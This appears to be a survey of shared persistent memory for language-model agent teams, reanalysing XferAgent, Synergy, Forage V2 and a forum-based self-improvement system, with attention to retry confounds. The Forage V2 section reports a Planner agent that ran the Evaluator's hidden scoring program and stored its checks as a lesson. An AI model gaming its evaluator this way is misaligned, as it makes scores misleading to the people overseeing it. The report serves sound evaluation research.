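# Shared Persistent Memory in Teams of Language-Model Agents: Whether Knowledge Builds Up Across Sessions

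## How agents keep a shared store, and what counts as accumulation

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a file system or a code runner and choosing each step based on the results so far. Shared persistent memory is a store of text, code or records that lasts beyond a single session and that several agents can read and write. Developers build shared stores because agents otherwise lose what they learned when a session ends. One agent may spend hours finding out how a piece of software behaves, and the next agent to use that software has to find it out again.

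Agents forget between sessions because of where a language model keeps information. Some of it is in the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The rest is in the context, the text the model can see while it works, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. A session, one stretch of an agent's work, begins with an empty working context. When the session ends, the context is lost unless someone has saved it, and whatever the agent learned is lost too, because none of it entered the weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this reset as the usual way of building and testing agents. The reset is convenient because a developer checking an agent's conduct only has to look at one task at a time.

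Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, point out that an agent starting a subtask has no record of a decision another agent made an hour earlier. Because of this reset, agents have to rediscover the project's conventions and failed approaches in each session, and agents in different sessions may reach different conclusions about them. The paper proposes a store that every agent reads at the start of a session and writes to at the end. The argument is conceptual and rests largely on practitioners' reports, and the paper does not measure how much such a store helps.

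### The cycle

We number the sessions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $M_t$ for the store's contents when session t starts. Each cycle has five steps.

1. Read. The agent facing task $x_t$ searches the store and copies the relevant part into its context: $r_t = R(M_t, x_t)$.
2. Attempt. It works on the task with $r_t$ in view and leaves a record $\tau_t$, the raw log of what it saw and did.
3. Receive an outcome. A verifier (a program that scores solutions automatically), a person or the agent's own judgement supplies a result $y_t$.
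4. Write. From the record and the result the agent produces something for later sessions: $w_t = F(\tau_t, y_t)$.
5. Tidy. The new entry joins the old ones, and an agent or a program may merge duplicates, correct errors and delete what no longer holds: $M_{t+1} = E(M_t, w_t)$.

The next session starts with $M_{t+1}$. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version of this scheme, with R for retrieval, F for formation and E for evolution. In that version, any number of agents can share one store, each retrieving a different part of it. Systems may also skip steps. Some retrieve only once, at the start of a task, and the simplest append every observation and never tidy the store.

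In an invented example of this cycle, a company uses a program that exports tables and has a setting, `row_cap`, that its manual never mentions. In session 1, agent A has to export the March sales, and the store is empty. The exported total falls short of the ledger. A tries other file formats and date ranges before finding that the program silently stops at 10,000 rows unless `row_cap` is 0. A changes the setting, the totals match, and A writes a note describing the symptom and the fix.

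In session 2, agent B has to export the customer list. B reads A's note and sets `row_cap` to 0, but the list is so long that the program runs out of memory and crashes. B then exports the list in parts, which works, and adds a note about doing so. Tidying merges the two notes into one: `row_cap` should be 0 for ordinary tables, and very long tables should be exported in parts. In session 3, agent C is auditing ten years of invoices, a task neither A nor B had seen. It reads the merged note and gets a complete export on the first try. All three agents run on the same model with the same weights, so C's advantage comes from the notes.

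Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a real handover much like this one. The test repository had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh session then had to choose a module. The second agent chose the unapproved module in all five runs without the store and in none with it. The result was the same for a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

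The design isolates the mechanism well, because agents cannot deduce a decision that the repository does not contain. It is also about as favourable a case as possible, with one fact, one handover and a question that the fact answers directly. The baseline is a little odd. Agents without the store called the choice a tie and guessed, which should give an error rate nearer 50% than 100%, so the models probably shared a preference for the wrong module.

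### What goes into a store, and who reads it

Agent A could have saved its discovery in several forms. The rawest is the record itself, every command and error message in order. A note is a shorter text that an agent writes for later agents. A skill is a program that later agents can run, in this case a script that counts the rows, sets `row_cap` and splits long tables. Distillation turns many records or notes into a short set of reusable lessons, for instance that anyone using this program should check export totals against the ledger. (The word has another meaning in machine learning, training one model on another's output, which is not the one intended here.)

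*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the same material by use, into what happened, what is known, and how to act. The same line of text can be a fact when one agent looks it up and an instruction when another follows it.

Material further removed from the raw record is quicker to read but easier to misapply. A raw record includes the circumstances, so a later agent can check whether they still hold, but the number of records grows with every interaction, and most of each one is irrelevant to the next task. A lesson fits in a sentence but may leave out the condition that made it true. For example, "Set `row_cap` to 0" is good advice unless the table is very long. A skill is even easier to misapply, because it may work only with the version of the tool that the agent wrote it for.

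Díaz and colleagues favor storing summaries and decisions over raw transcripts, with agents retrieving only what the current task needs. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites work in which repeated rewriting by a language model first made a memory more useful and then less useful, while plain stored episodes stayed competitive.

Some evidence favours tidying before sharing. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), a system named ShareMem first condenses sessions into local stores. It then passes the accepted edits to a shared store, where a manager program can add, replace, remove or keep entries. This shared store was smaller, took fewer resources to build and was more useful than one written straight from raw sessions. However, the experimenters rebuilt the local stores between runs, so they compared two whole writing procedures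 and did not isolate the effect of the final step.

A store may serve one agent across its own sessions, a team on a common project, or a whole population of agents. *OpenKAGE* (2026) keeps a knowledge graph and a skill library for a group of agents, and its experimenters moved both into a newly started group. This directly tests whether the knowledge is in the store. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a single repository for a population of agents with different goals. Producer agents deposit their records, consumer agents retrieve them, and an agent can do both.

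Lessons can fail to reach later sessions without anyone noticing. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how agents acquire skill over many sessions, includes an agent program, prime-agent, that by default saves its lessons in a store that is deleted when the session ends. Only entries marked as global reach later sessions. Running on the model GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent never created the global store in 600 sessions. It returned to earlier tasks with an empty memory each time, and did no better on those returns than a version with no memory. Part of the cause was a software fault that stopped the routine for refining lessons from loading in any of the 600 sessions.

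### History: from one agent's memory to a shared one

Earlier systems gave memory to a single agent. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that failed a task wrote a short diagnosis and read it before trying again. The memory usually held one to three such reflections. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a written reflection improved the score by 8 percentage points more than a copy of the previous attempt's record did, which was early evidence in favour of notes. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs that its agent wrote to play Minecraft. Each program that passed a check by a second instance of GPT-4 went into a library with a description of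 what it did, and the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs for each new task. In a fresh game world, it made four unfamiliar items in 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, against 26 to 36 for a version without the library. A different agent, AutoGPT, completed none of its 12 trials without Voyager's library and 4 of 12 with it.

That last result was small, but it showed one agent's memory helping another. ExpeL, published in 2024, retrieved both past records and insights drawn from collections of them. Agent Workflow Memory, from the same year, extracted reusable routines from successful web-browsing sessions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that it raised success rates by 24.6% on the Mind2Web benchmark and 51.1% on WebArena. Sharing memories between agents was still mostly a plan, and *MetaReflection* (2024), which distilled an agent's past reflections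 into standing instructions, named it as future work. By 2025, a system named G-Memory was organizing the histories of whole teams into a graph of dialogues, queries and insights, from which agents could retrieve either the raw dialogues or the insights.

### Growth and accumulation

A store that gets longer has grown. Knowledge accumulates in it only when later agents do better because of what earlier agents wrote. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives a way to measure this, by running matched agents on the same task with the store intact and with the store wiped:

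$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$

Here P is the average score or success rate. Suppose 9 in 10 agents in C's position finish the audit when they have the merged note, and 4 in 10 finish it with an empty store. The gap is 0.5, and the notes caused it if nothing else differs between the two groups. A gap that widens as t rises is stronger evidence of accumulation, because it means later entries are adding to earlier ones and the team isn't just relying on its first good note.

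The gap can stay at zero even as the store grows. An entry helps only if it survives tidying, a later agent finds it and acts on it, and the action improves the result. Fifty new entries recording that an export went well would lengthen the store and make the entry about `row_cap` harder to find.

Wu and You (2026), in *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, measured both how much the store grew and how much it helped. Agents wrote programs to draw 668 characters and character parts, ordered within each group by number of strokes. The drawing agents only read the store. After each batch, usually of 50 items, a human graded the drawings without knowing which condition produced them, and a separate curator agent then updated the store.

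The curator's free-form notes grew to 5,111 lines. First-attempt success was 37.4% with the notes and 32.8% without any memory, a gain of 4.6 percentage points that chance is unlikely to explain. The gain did not widen as the notes grew. Over the last 300 items, when the notes were longest, success was 16.7% with them and 15.0% without any memory, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A second store, which combined notes with a library of drawing functions, did better on that final stretch, at 22.0%, but its lead over the whole run was only 2.8 points and could be due to chance. The later characters were also harder, so the study cannot separate the effect of the store's age from that of task difficulty. The agents could use good information when they had it: with stroke coordinates for each target character, agents with the function library went from 22.8% to 47.2% on the last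 250 items. But those coordinates described the exact character the agent had to draw, and it remains unknown whether any store of past attempts could supply information as good.

The store is a plausible cause of improvement because the model's weights are fixed. The agent in session 100 runs on the same model as the agent in session 1, so a steady gain between them must come from something other than the model. But the store is not the only possible source. Later agents may have had extra attempts at the same tasks, and because a language model's output varies from run to run, a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. Reading a store also adds text and computation, either of which might help regardless of what the text contains. The later tasks may also be easier, or so similar to earlier ones that the store already contains the answers.

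Each rival explanation needs its own comparison. A no-store baseline shows what the agents can do without the store, and giving that baseline equal attempts and equal computation rules out extra attempts and extra computation as explanations. Held-out tasks, which were not used to build the store, guard against copied answers. A single-run evaluation, in which an agent attempts each task once with no saved experience, provides only $P_{\text{reset}}$, one of the two terms in the subtraction.

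## Repeated passes over the same tasks: XferAgent, Synergy and Forage V2

One way to test a shared store is to have agents repeat the same tasks several times, keeping their notes from earlier passes, and see whether their scores rise. XferAgent, Synergy and Forage V2 all reported tests of this kind in 2026, and the first two report gains of about 20 percentage points. Such gains are hard to interpret because by the third pass an agent has had three chances at every task, and its store may include notes about the task it is working on.

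### Three passes over 165 questions

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents that run on different software learn from one another. Each agent has a local store, and all of them contribute to a shared one. Entries are short texts labelled as successes or failures and linked to similar entries. A failure entry describes a strategy to avoid or a check to make, and leaves out the wrong answer. Before an entry goes into the shared store, the system also removes the question, the final answer and the full record of the session.

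When an agent starts a task, the system shows it a handful of entries, chosen by their similarity to the task and by how well agents did on past tasks when shown those entries. A grader then scores the answer, and the system credits that score to every entry the agent was shown. The system also turns the attempt into a new entry, so the grader's verdict on each question can reach the agents on the next pass.

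Li and colleagues ran three passes over 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, documents and several steps of reasoning. The memory stores started empty and carried over from each pass to the next. A question counted as solved if the agents had solved it on any pass so far. By this measure, accuracy was 56.36% after one pass, 67.88% after two and 74.55% after three. Agents without memory, which answered each question once, scored 52.12%.

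Li and colleagues say themselves that this baseline does not control for repeated attempts. To see how much that could matter, suppose that agents without a store solve each question with the same probability p on every try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.5212 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.4788³, or about 89%. On that assumption, three tries with no memory would beat XferAgent's 74.55%. But if the agents always solve some questions and never solve the rest, extra tries add nothing and the score stays at 52.12%.

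Real questions differ in difficulty, so the truth should lie between the two. If question i has success probability $p_i$, the expected score after k tries is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all the questions, which depends on both the average difficulty and its spread. A made-up example shows how easily extra tries could produce XferAgent's curve. Suppose agents without memory always solve 37 of the 165 questions, never solve 30, and have a 50% chance per try on each of the other 98. The table gives the expected number of questions solved at least once.

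| Tries per question | XferAgent, with its stores (observed) | No memory, same odds on every question | No memory, invented mix | No memory, always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 2 | 112 | 127 | 110.5 | 86 |
| 3 | 123 | 147 | 122.75 | 86 |

The mix is tuned to match the third-pass figure, and there is no evidence that GAIA questions divide this way. Still, a team that learned nothing could have produced nearly the same second- and third-pass results.

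Data from another benchmark point the other way. *Hippo* (2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, reports results for agents without memory on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. These agents succeeded on 64.3% of attempts on average and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If attempts were independent and every task had the same odds of success, the second figure would have been almost 100%. The agents must therefore have solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never, and seven extra attempts added only 9.3 points. If extra attempts helped by the same amount on GAIA, they would explain less than half of XferAgent's 22.4-point lead over its baseline, but the effect may differ because the tasks and agents are different. Running the no-memory agents three times on GAIA would have shown how much of the lead came from extra attempts.

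Copied answers cannot explain the rise, because the cumulative score counts each question only once and an agent gains nothing by retrieving its own earlier success. Any gain from the store was therefore on questions the agents had previously failed. The store may have supplied lessons from other questions, or warnings from a failed attempt at the same one. Only lessons from other questions would help a later team with different work.

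### The equal-attempts control

An equal-attempts control gives agents without the store as many tries as agents with it, and counts successes the same way. *MemRL* (2026), a paper on another memory system, includes such a baseline, usually called Pass@k. An unchanged model with no memory produces k independent solutions, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes. *Hippo* requires a self-improving method to beat direct retries under the same feedback and success criterion.

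The condition about feedback matters because an agent that knows its last answer was wrong can avoid repeating it. A thorough test of XferAgent would therefore need two baselines, one where agents retry without feedback or lessons and one where they learn only whether each earlier answer was right. The difference between the full system's performance and the second baseline would show how much the lessons helped.

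Extra computation may have a modest effect. In Hippo's WebArena tests, allowing the agent more steps raised success by an average of 0.9%. Extra attempts are the larger concern, and they accumulate in longer designs such as Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement, which runs for ten generations.

### XferAgent on new questions

Held-out questions avoid the problem because each agent answers them once. In one such test, Li and colleagues built XferAgent's stores from the 165 questions, froze them, and gave the agents 301 new GAIA questions. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy was 52.16% with the stores and 48.17% with no memory, a difference of 12 questions. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the difference was 6 questions. Both differences could be due to chance. Five other memory systems running on Luna scored between 41.86% and 47.51%, all below the result with no memory, so giving an agent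 more text does not help by itself.

In the same test, accuracy with Luna fell by 5.32 points when agents could read only their local stores, and by 1.33 points when they could read only the shared one. Taking away the shared store reduced accuracy more, which suggests that shared experience contributes more than local experience, although Li and colleagues conclude the opposite.

A second test varied the number of contributors. Groups of two, four and eight agents each built a shared store, and every agent worked through 20 questions drawn at random from a pool of 105. The same agent, with the same local memory, then answered 60 held-out questions using each store, so only the shared store differed. Its average accuracy was 40.4% with two contributors, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight.

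This is better evidence than the three passes, because the receiving agent had one try at each question and none of the questions had been used to build the store. It is weaker evidence about teamwork, because the larger team also had more experience. Eight agents logged 160 attempts, compared with 40 for two agents, and given the random draws they would have covered about 86 different questions, compared with 36. One agent working through 86 questions might have built an equally useful store. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the number of agents from the amount of experience. They also don't report how the receiving agent scored on the 60 questions without memory, so it is unclear whether the smallest store helped or hurt.

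The averages are also noisy. Each is the unweighted mean of the scores at three difficulty levels, and the hardest level has only 13 questions. Correct answers there rose from two to four (15.4% to 30.8%), which accounts for about a third of the overall rise. In a separate check on 45 held-out questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings that turned out not to affect which entries the agent received, yet accuracy ranged from 46.67% to 57.78%. Each step from 40.4% to 47.2% to 55.0% is smaller than that range, although the total rise is somewhat larger. A larger store probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

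### Synergy and the best of fifteen passes

*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose agent that stores "experience" from its tasks. Each entry contains the inferred intent of a task, a condensed script of how the agent went about it, a digest of the raw record, and estimates of how useful the entry is. For a new task, the system finds entries with a similar intent and ranks them by similarity and estimated value, with a bonus for entries it has seldom tried. It then puts the top few into the agent's context, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look anything up.

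The value estimates depend on rewards. On a benchmark, the reward can come directly from the test result. In ordinary use, a separate reward agent infers it from the next few messages in the conversation. The system rates five aspects of each attempt, including the outcome and the quality of execution, as −1, 0 or 1. It updates an entry's value Q only after a later task has reused that entry:

$$Q \leftarrow (1 - \alpha c)\,Q + \alpha c\, r$$

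Here r is the reward, c is the reward agent's confidence in it, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2 and full confidence, an entry's value rises from 0 to 0.2 after one successful reuse and to 0.36 after two. The rule credits an entry for any success that follows its use, whether or not the entry contributed.

Nie and colleagues ran Synergy repeatedly over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests for each fix. With the model Qwen 3.5, Synergy solved 63.0% on the first pass and reached a best score of 82.6% over 15 passes. With Nex 1.1, it went from 60.8% to 83.0% over 12 passes. On OpenRCA, where agents diagnose faults in running software, its score with Qwen 3.5 went from 11.94% to 29.6% over eight passes. In all three cases, more than 70% of the gain came by the fifth pass.

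The final figures are the best scores observed, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the underlying success rate. With 500 tasks and a true success rate of 63%, chance would typically shift a single pass's score by about 2 points, and the best of 15 passes would average less than 4 points above the true rate, which is too little to explain most of the 19.6-point rise. Nie and colleagues also describe the curves as climbing steadily, which would put the best pass at or near the end.

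Extra attempts are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain, though they work differently than in XferAgent. Nie and colleagues score every pass afresh, so an agent with no memory should stay around 63% however many times it repeats the test. But an agent with a store can reuse a lucky success. If it happens to fix a bug on the fourth pass, the system can save that attempt's script and digest, then retrieve them for the same bug on the fifth. A much simpler program could do the same by saving every fix that passed the tests and resubmitting it. After 15 passes, that program would score the share of bugs the agent could solve at least once in 15 tries without memory. The paper does not report this figure, which is the one to compare with 82.6%.

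Nie and colleagues tested whether a fresh agent could use the store. They took experience from earlier runs on the OneMillion Benchmark, which covers professional work in finance, law, healthcare, industry and natural science, and gave it to an agent that had taken no part in those runs. An identical agent started without it. The mean score was 48.44 with the experience and 20.64 without it, and the pass rates were 23.51% and 3.79%. Scores on this benchmark can fall below zero, and the share of tasks with a negative score was 3.78% with the experience and 21.28% without it.

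These large differences show that the store holds useful information that can pass from one agent to another. It remains unclear how general that information is. The experience came from the same benchmark, and each of Synergy's passes covers the full set of tasks, so the store would have included attempts at the test questions themselves. Nie and colleagues argue that the agent is reusing strategies rather than memorized answers because all five fields improved by at least 22 points, but notes on the test questions would also have raised scores in every field. Hiding any entry that came from the question the agent is answering would separate the two explanations. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested transfer to a different benchmark.

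### Forage V2: more lessons, same number of rounds

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) handles tasks that don't specify how much there is to find. In the paper, agents collect data on every desktop graphics card NVIDIA released from 1990 to 2024. An Evaluator agent estimates how many cards exist and judges how complete the collection is, while a Planner agent writes programs to gather the data. Neither can see the other's code. After each run, both agents write down lessons, which the system stores as text files and never overwrites. The system adds an index of these files to the agents' instructions at the start of the next run. The only feedback is the Evaluator's own assessment, since there is no outside grader.

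Over six runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the store grew from 0 lessons to 54, but the lessons did not reduce the number of rounds or raise coverage, the share of the estimated total that the agents had collected. Every run took four rounds of evaluating and collecting. Coverage was already 100% in the first run, which began with an empty store, then 98% in the second and 100% in the other four.

Coverage had no room to rise. Xie also calls four rounds the minimum possible, but a run with a weaker model later finished the same task in three. Two other measures may have improved a little. The average cost of a run fell from $5.31 over the first three runs to $4.79 over the last three, although the fourth run was among the most expensive. The Evaluator's estimates of the total also drew closer together. The first two runs ended at 285 and 303 cards, and the last four ended between 265 and 274. The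 agents may have come to understand the subject better, or later agents may only have adopted the definitions they read. The estimates can't be checked against an agreed count, because the total depends on choices such as whether variants with different memory count as separate cards.

Xie's more informative comparison used the weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the same task in six runs without the store and six that started with the lessons from Opus.

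| Six runs each | Sonnet without the store | Sonnet with lessons from Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Average rounds | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Average cost | $9.40 | $5.13 |
| Estimated number of cards | 320–411 | 266–359 |

Here the store made a clear difference to time and cost, and the lessons in it plausibly explain why. One lesson was that a major database of graphics cards blocks automated access. Another was to start from a product list written into the program, because Wikipedia's tables are difficult to parse. Agents without these lessons spent several rounds fixing parsing errors. The coverage figures are harder to compare, because the agents in each run measured coverage against their own estimate, and those with lessons had set a smaller target.

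Three of the runs with lessons ended on 266 cards. Xie presents this as strong evidence that shared knowledge improves an agent's judgement of what counts as complete. But the runs were not independent, because the store contained an entry naming 266 as the stable answer. In the sixth run, the Evaluator also cited the agreement of earlier runs when it settled on that number. None of the six Opus runs had ended on 266, so the figure probably entered the store during Sonnet's own runs. Xie concedes that later agents may have anchored on it.

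Forage V2 also shows how a store can preserve a way of gaming a test. During development, a Planner working on a mathematics problem found and ran the Evaluator's hidden scoring program. It then recorded what the program checked for as a lesson, which later runs inherited. In a design with repeated passes, a leak like this would look like learning. Xie discarded the affected runs and moved the two agents into separate workspaces.

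### A single pass through new tasks

Gains are smaller when agents meet each task only once. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a command line and a folder where it could save how-to notes, which they call skills. The agent worked in a fixed order through tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for general administration. A second agent, using the same model, did the same tasks without the folder. Both had one attempt at each task, so extra attempts can't explain any difference between them.

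| Platform | Tasks | Success without skills | Success with skills | Cost per task without skills | Cost per task with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 330 | 73.6% | 77.0% | $0.78 | $0.44 |
| GitLab | 192 | 76.5% | 78.1% | $0.28 | $0.31 |
| ERPNext | 207 | 67.6% | 72.9% | $0.46 | $0.35 |

The gain was largest on ERPNext, the platform the model probably knew least about from training, at 5.3 points, compared with 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. The skills mostly recorded what the agent had learned by trial and error, such as which software field corresponds to which on-screen label. On GitLab, whose interface is well documented, the agent wrote to the folder only three times.

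The GitLab gain amounts to about three tasks and may well be noise. When Bechard and colleagues repeated their GitLab tests with another model and no skills folder, success rates had a standard deviation of around 2 points between runs. ServiceNow results varied less, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the 3.4-point gain there is more credible. But both gains come from comparing one run with the folder to one without. Bechard and colleagues say the sizes of the gains depend on task order and should not be taken as precise estimates.

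The ServiceNow tasks also overlap, since they are 33 kinds of task with ten variants each. An agent that learns how to order one laptop from the catalogue may soon have to order the same model with different options. This makes the test a fair one for office work, where the same jobs recur with new details, but it gives the store more chance to help than unfamiliar problems would. Even so, the store added far less than the 20 or so points that XferAgent and Synergy gained over repeated passes. Its clearest benefit on ServiceNow was a 43.7% drop in cost per task, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how the platform worked.

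## A forum that turns attempts into lessons: Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement

In Bechard and colleagues' tests, a single agent wrote all the how-to notes and decided what to keep. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, by Wang, Yoon and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (2026), adds a discussion step between attempting a task and adding to the shared store. Each agent in the experiments is new, makes one attempt at one task, and leaves behind only what it writes to the store. The model, tools and basic instructions stay fixed while the store changes. The paper compares this arrangement with systems that improve by rewriting an agent's prompts or code.

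### Three stages

The experiments run in rounds called generations. In each generation, the system starts one agent on each unsolved task. Each agent receives a table of earlier attempts at its task and their outcomes, the lessons stored about that task, and a set of lessons drawn from all the tasks. After the attempts, the system updates the store of lessons in three stages.

The first stage is a discussion thread for each task. In each post, an agent must name one assumption its attempt relied on, quote evidence for it, propose one specific change for the next agent to try, and predict its effect. The software rejects the post unless the agent has first looked up what the store holds on that task. Since only one agent per generation attempts each task, the earlier posts in a thread come mainly from previous generations.

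In the second stage, the agents from all the tasks post in one thread, in two rounds. In the first round, each agent offers a concrete finding from its own task, such as a function call or a type of error, and names another task where it might help. In the second, each agent must agree with another agent's post, disagree with it, or combine it with other findings, and name the tasks that support its view. Open disagreement is rare. In one Haiku 4.5 run on each of the five benchmarks, 73 of 1,354 second-round posts contained the word "disagree".

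In the third stage, distillation, a model condenses the threads into short bundles. Each bundle has six kinds of entry: insights, confirmed constraints, rejected hypotheses, pitfalls, checks and next steps. Each entry also has fields for its evidence, when it applies and when it does not. An entry about `row_cap`, for instance, could list very long tables as an exception. Each unsolved task gets its own bundle, drawn only from that task's thread. Another bundle, drawn only from the cross-task thread, goes to all agents.

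### From a failed attempt to a solution

One of the paper's examples comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids contain a rectangle and a marker cell. One agent assumed that a marker above the rectangle meant the rectangle should stay as it was, and got the puzzle wrong. It posted a broad warning in the cross-task thread that a marker does not necessarily show where a shape should extend. Another agent disagreed, because it had just solved a different puzzle in which the marker's position did set the direction of movement.

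The lesson that reached the next agent was narrower than the warning. It excluded only the exact rule that had failed and listed four other ideas to test. The last idea was that the marker's position gives the direction or size of the change. The second agent solved the puzzle with a rule of this kind, extending the rectangle until it reached the marker.

Wang and colleagues credit the disagreement with preserving that idea, but their description of the software makes this doubtful. The narrower lesson was in the puzzle's own bundle, which draws only on that puzzle's thread, but the disagreement took place in the cross-task thread. The disagreement may still have reached the second agent through the bundle that every agent reads. The second agent might also have found the rule without any notes.

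A programming example fits the described process better. Two agents, one working in Java and one in Rust, failed the same exercise, which asks for linked cells, like those in a spreadsheet, that send a notification when their values change. The Java agent first posted that both versions needed the same check before sending a notification, then withdrew the claim after reading about the Rust attempt. The Rust program updated its cells in a loop, so it had been sending notifications for temporary values. It needed to save all the values before the loop and compare them afterwards. The cross-task bundle recorded a separate rule for each way of updating cells. The next Rust agent solved the exercise by saving and comparing the values, and a Java agent solved its version one generation later.

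Some arguments did not lead to a solution. In one task, agents disagreed over several generations about which cells count as neighbours on a board of hexagons, and none of the ten agents working on the task solved it.

Wang and colleagues did not test the three stages separately, so a simpler store might have worked as well. *Meta-Harness* (2026) gives a reason to test this. It describes a system for revising the program that surrounds a model, in which an agent used information about earlier designs to design new programs for classifying text. The median design scored 34.6% when the agent saw only the earlier scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the raw records.

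### The comparison with agents that rewrite themselves

The experimenters used 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, Polyglot (programming exercises in six languages) and SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects). They also used all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at the command line. Each run lasted ten generations, and the scores for the forum system are averages of three runs. In the main comparison, the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

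The two main rival systems store their improvements in the agent itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to an archive. It then picks parents for later versions from this archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can also rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes.

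The two approaches overlap. HyperAgents programs sometimes gave themselves a persistent memory, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

| Benchmark (50 tasks each) | Forum system | HyperAgents | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 86.7%, $76 | 70%, $234 | not run |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 82.7%, $80 | 60%, $188 | not run |
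| Polyglot | 68.0%, $126 | 52%, $190 | 58%, $281 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0%, $208 | 42%, $431 | 54%, $713 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the forum system solved about 41 of the 50 puzzles and HyperAgents solved 30. On SWE-bench Pro, the forum system solved 32 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 27. The costs cover every model call in a run, including those for the forum discussions and the self-rewriting.

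The forum system's scores are cumulative. A task leaves the pool as soon as an agent solves it, so it counts as solved if any of up to ten agents succeeded. On the ARC puzzles, each agent submits two answers for each test grid, so a run allows up to 20 answers per grid. On Polyglot, an agent that fails sees the last 50 lines of the test output and gets a second try in the same session.

Each rival's score comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much it would vary. In their original papers, both rivals are scored by how many tasks the best version of the agent solves with one try at each. Wang and colleagues say they reran both under their own evaluation protocol, but not whether a task counted as solved if any version of the agent had solved it.

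Dropping solved tasks also saves money. The forum system makes new attempts only at unsolved tasks, while a self-rewriting system has to test each new version on tasks that earlier versions could already do. A program that simply retried unsolved tasks would save the same amount without the cost of a forum.

### How much ten attempts could explain

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a control that gives the same agents ten tries without the store, so it is unknown how many tasks they would have solved that way. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, by a different team (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the number of attempts can affect results. It studies a method that repeatedly revises an agent's harness, the program of prompts, tools and memory around the model. The method got five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same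 89 tasks, while simpler methods got five tries at each task. The table shows averages over three models.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original harness, one try | 67.6% |
| Best revised harness, one try | 69.7% |
| Revised harnesses, solved in any of five rounds | 79.0% |
| Original harness, five independent tries | 82.0% |
| Original harness, five tries, each after reading a summary of the last try and its result | 87.1% |

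The harness-revising method gains 9.3 points just from counting a task as solved if any round solves it. The forum system led the Darwin Gödel Machine by 10 points on both Polyglot and SWE-bench Pro. If the rivals were scored on one try per task, a similar counting difference would explain nearly all of that lead. The forum system's leads over HyperAgents were larger, at 16 to 23 points, but it had up to ten attempts, compared with five in this test, so the counting difference could be larger too.

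The last row of the table is more encouraging for shared notes. Agents that read about the previous try had a solve rate 5 points higher than agents that made the same number of tries from scratch, and all three models showed a gain. Retrying with notes on a failed attempt can therefore work better than retrying without them. The test did not cover lessons from other tasks, which are the purpose of the forum's second stage.

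On Terminal-Bench 2 itself, the forum system solved 43.8% of tasks, or about 39 of 89. Wang, Yoon and colleagues compare this with six Haiku 4.5 scores listed in *Meta-Harness*, which range from 13.9% to 37.6%. Those are pass rates for other systems, each running under its own harness, while the forum system's score is cumulative over ten generations. Wang, Yoon and colleagues leave out the same list's score of 27.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and a close relative of the agents in the forum system. The forum system scored 16 points higher than Claude Code, which is about the gain Wang, Zhu and colleagues got from five plain tries with GPT-5.4 mini, from 56.9% to 74.1%. They used a stronger model and a corrected set of tasks, so the match is only suggestive.

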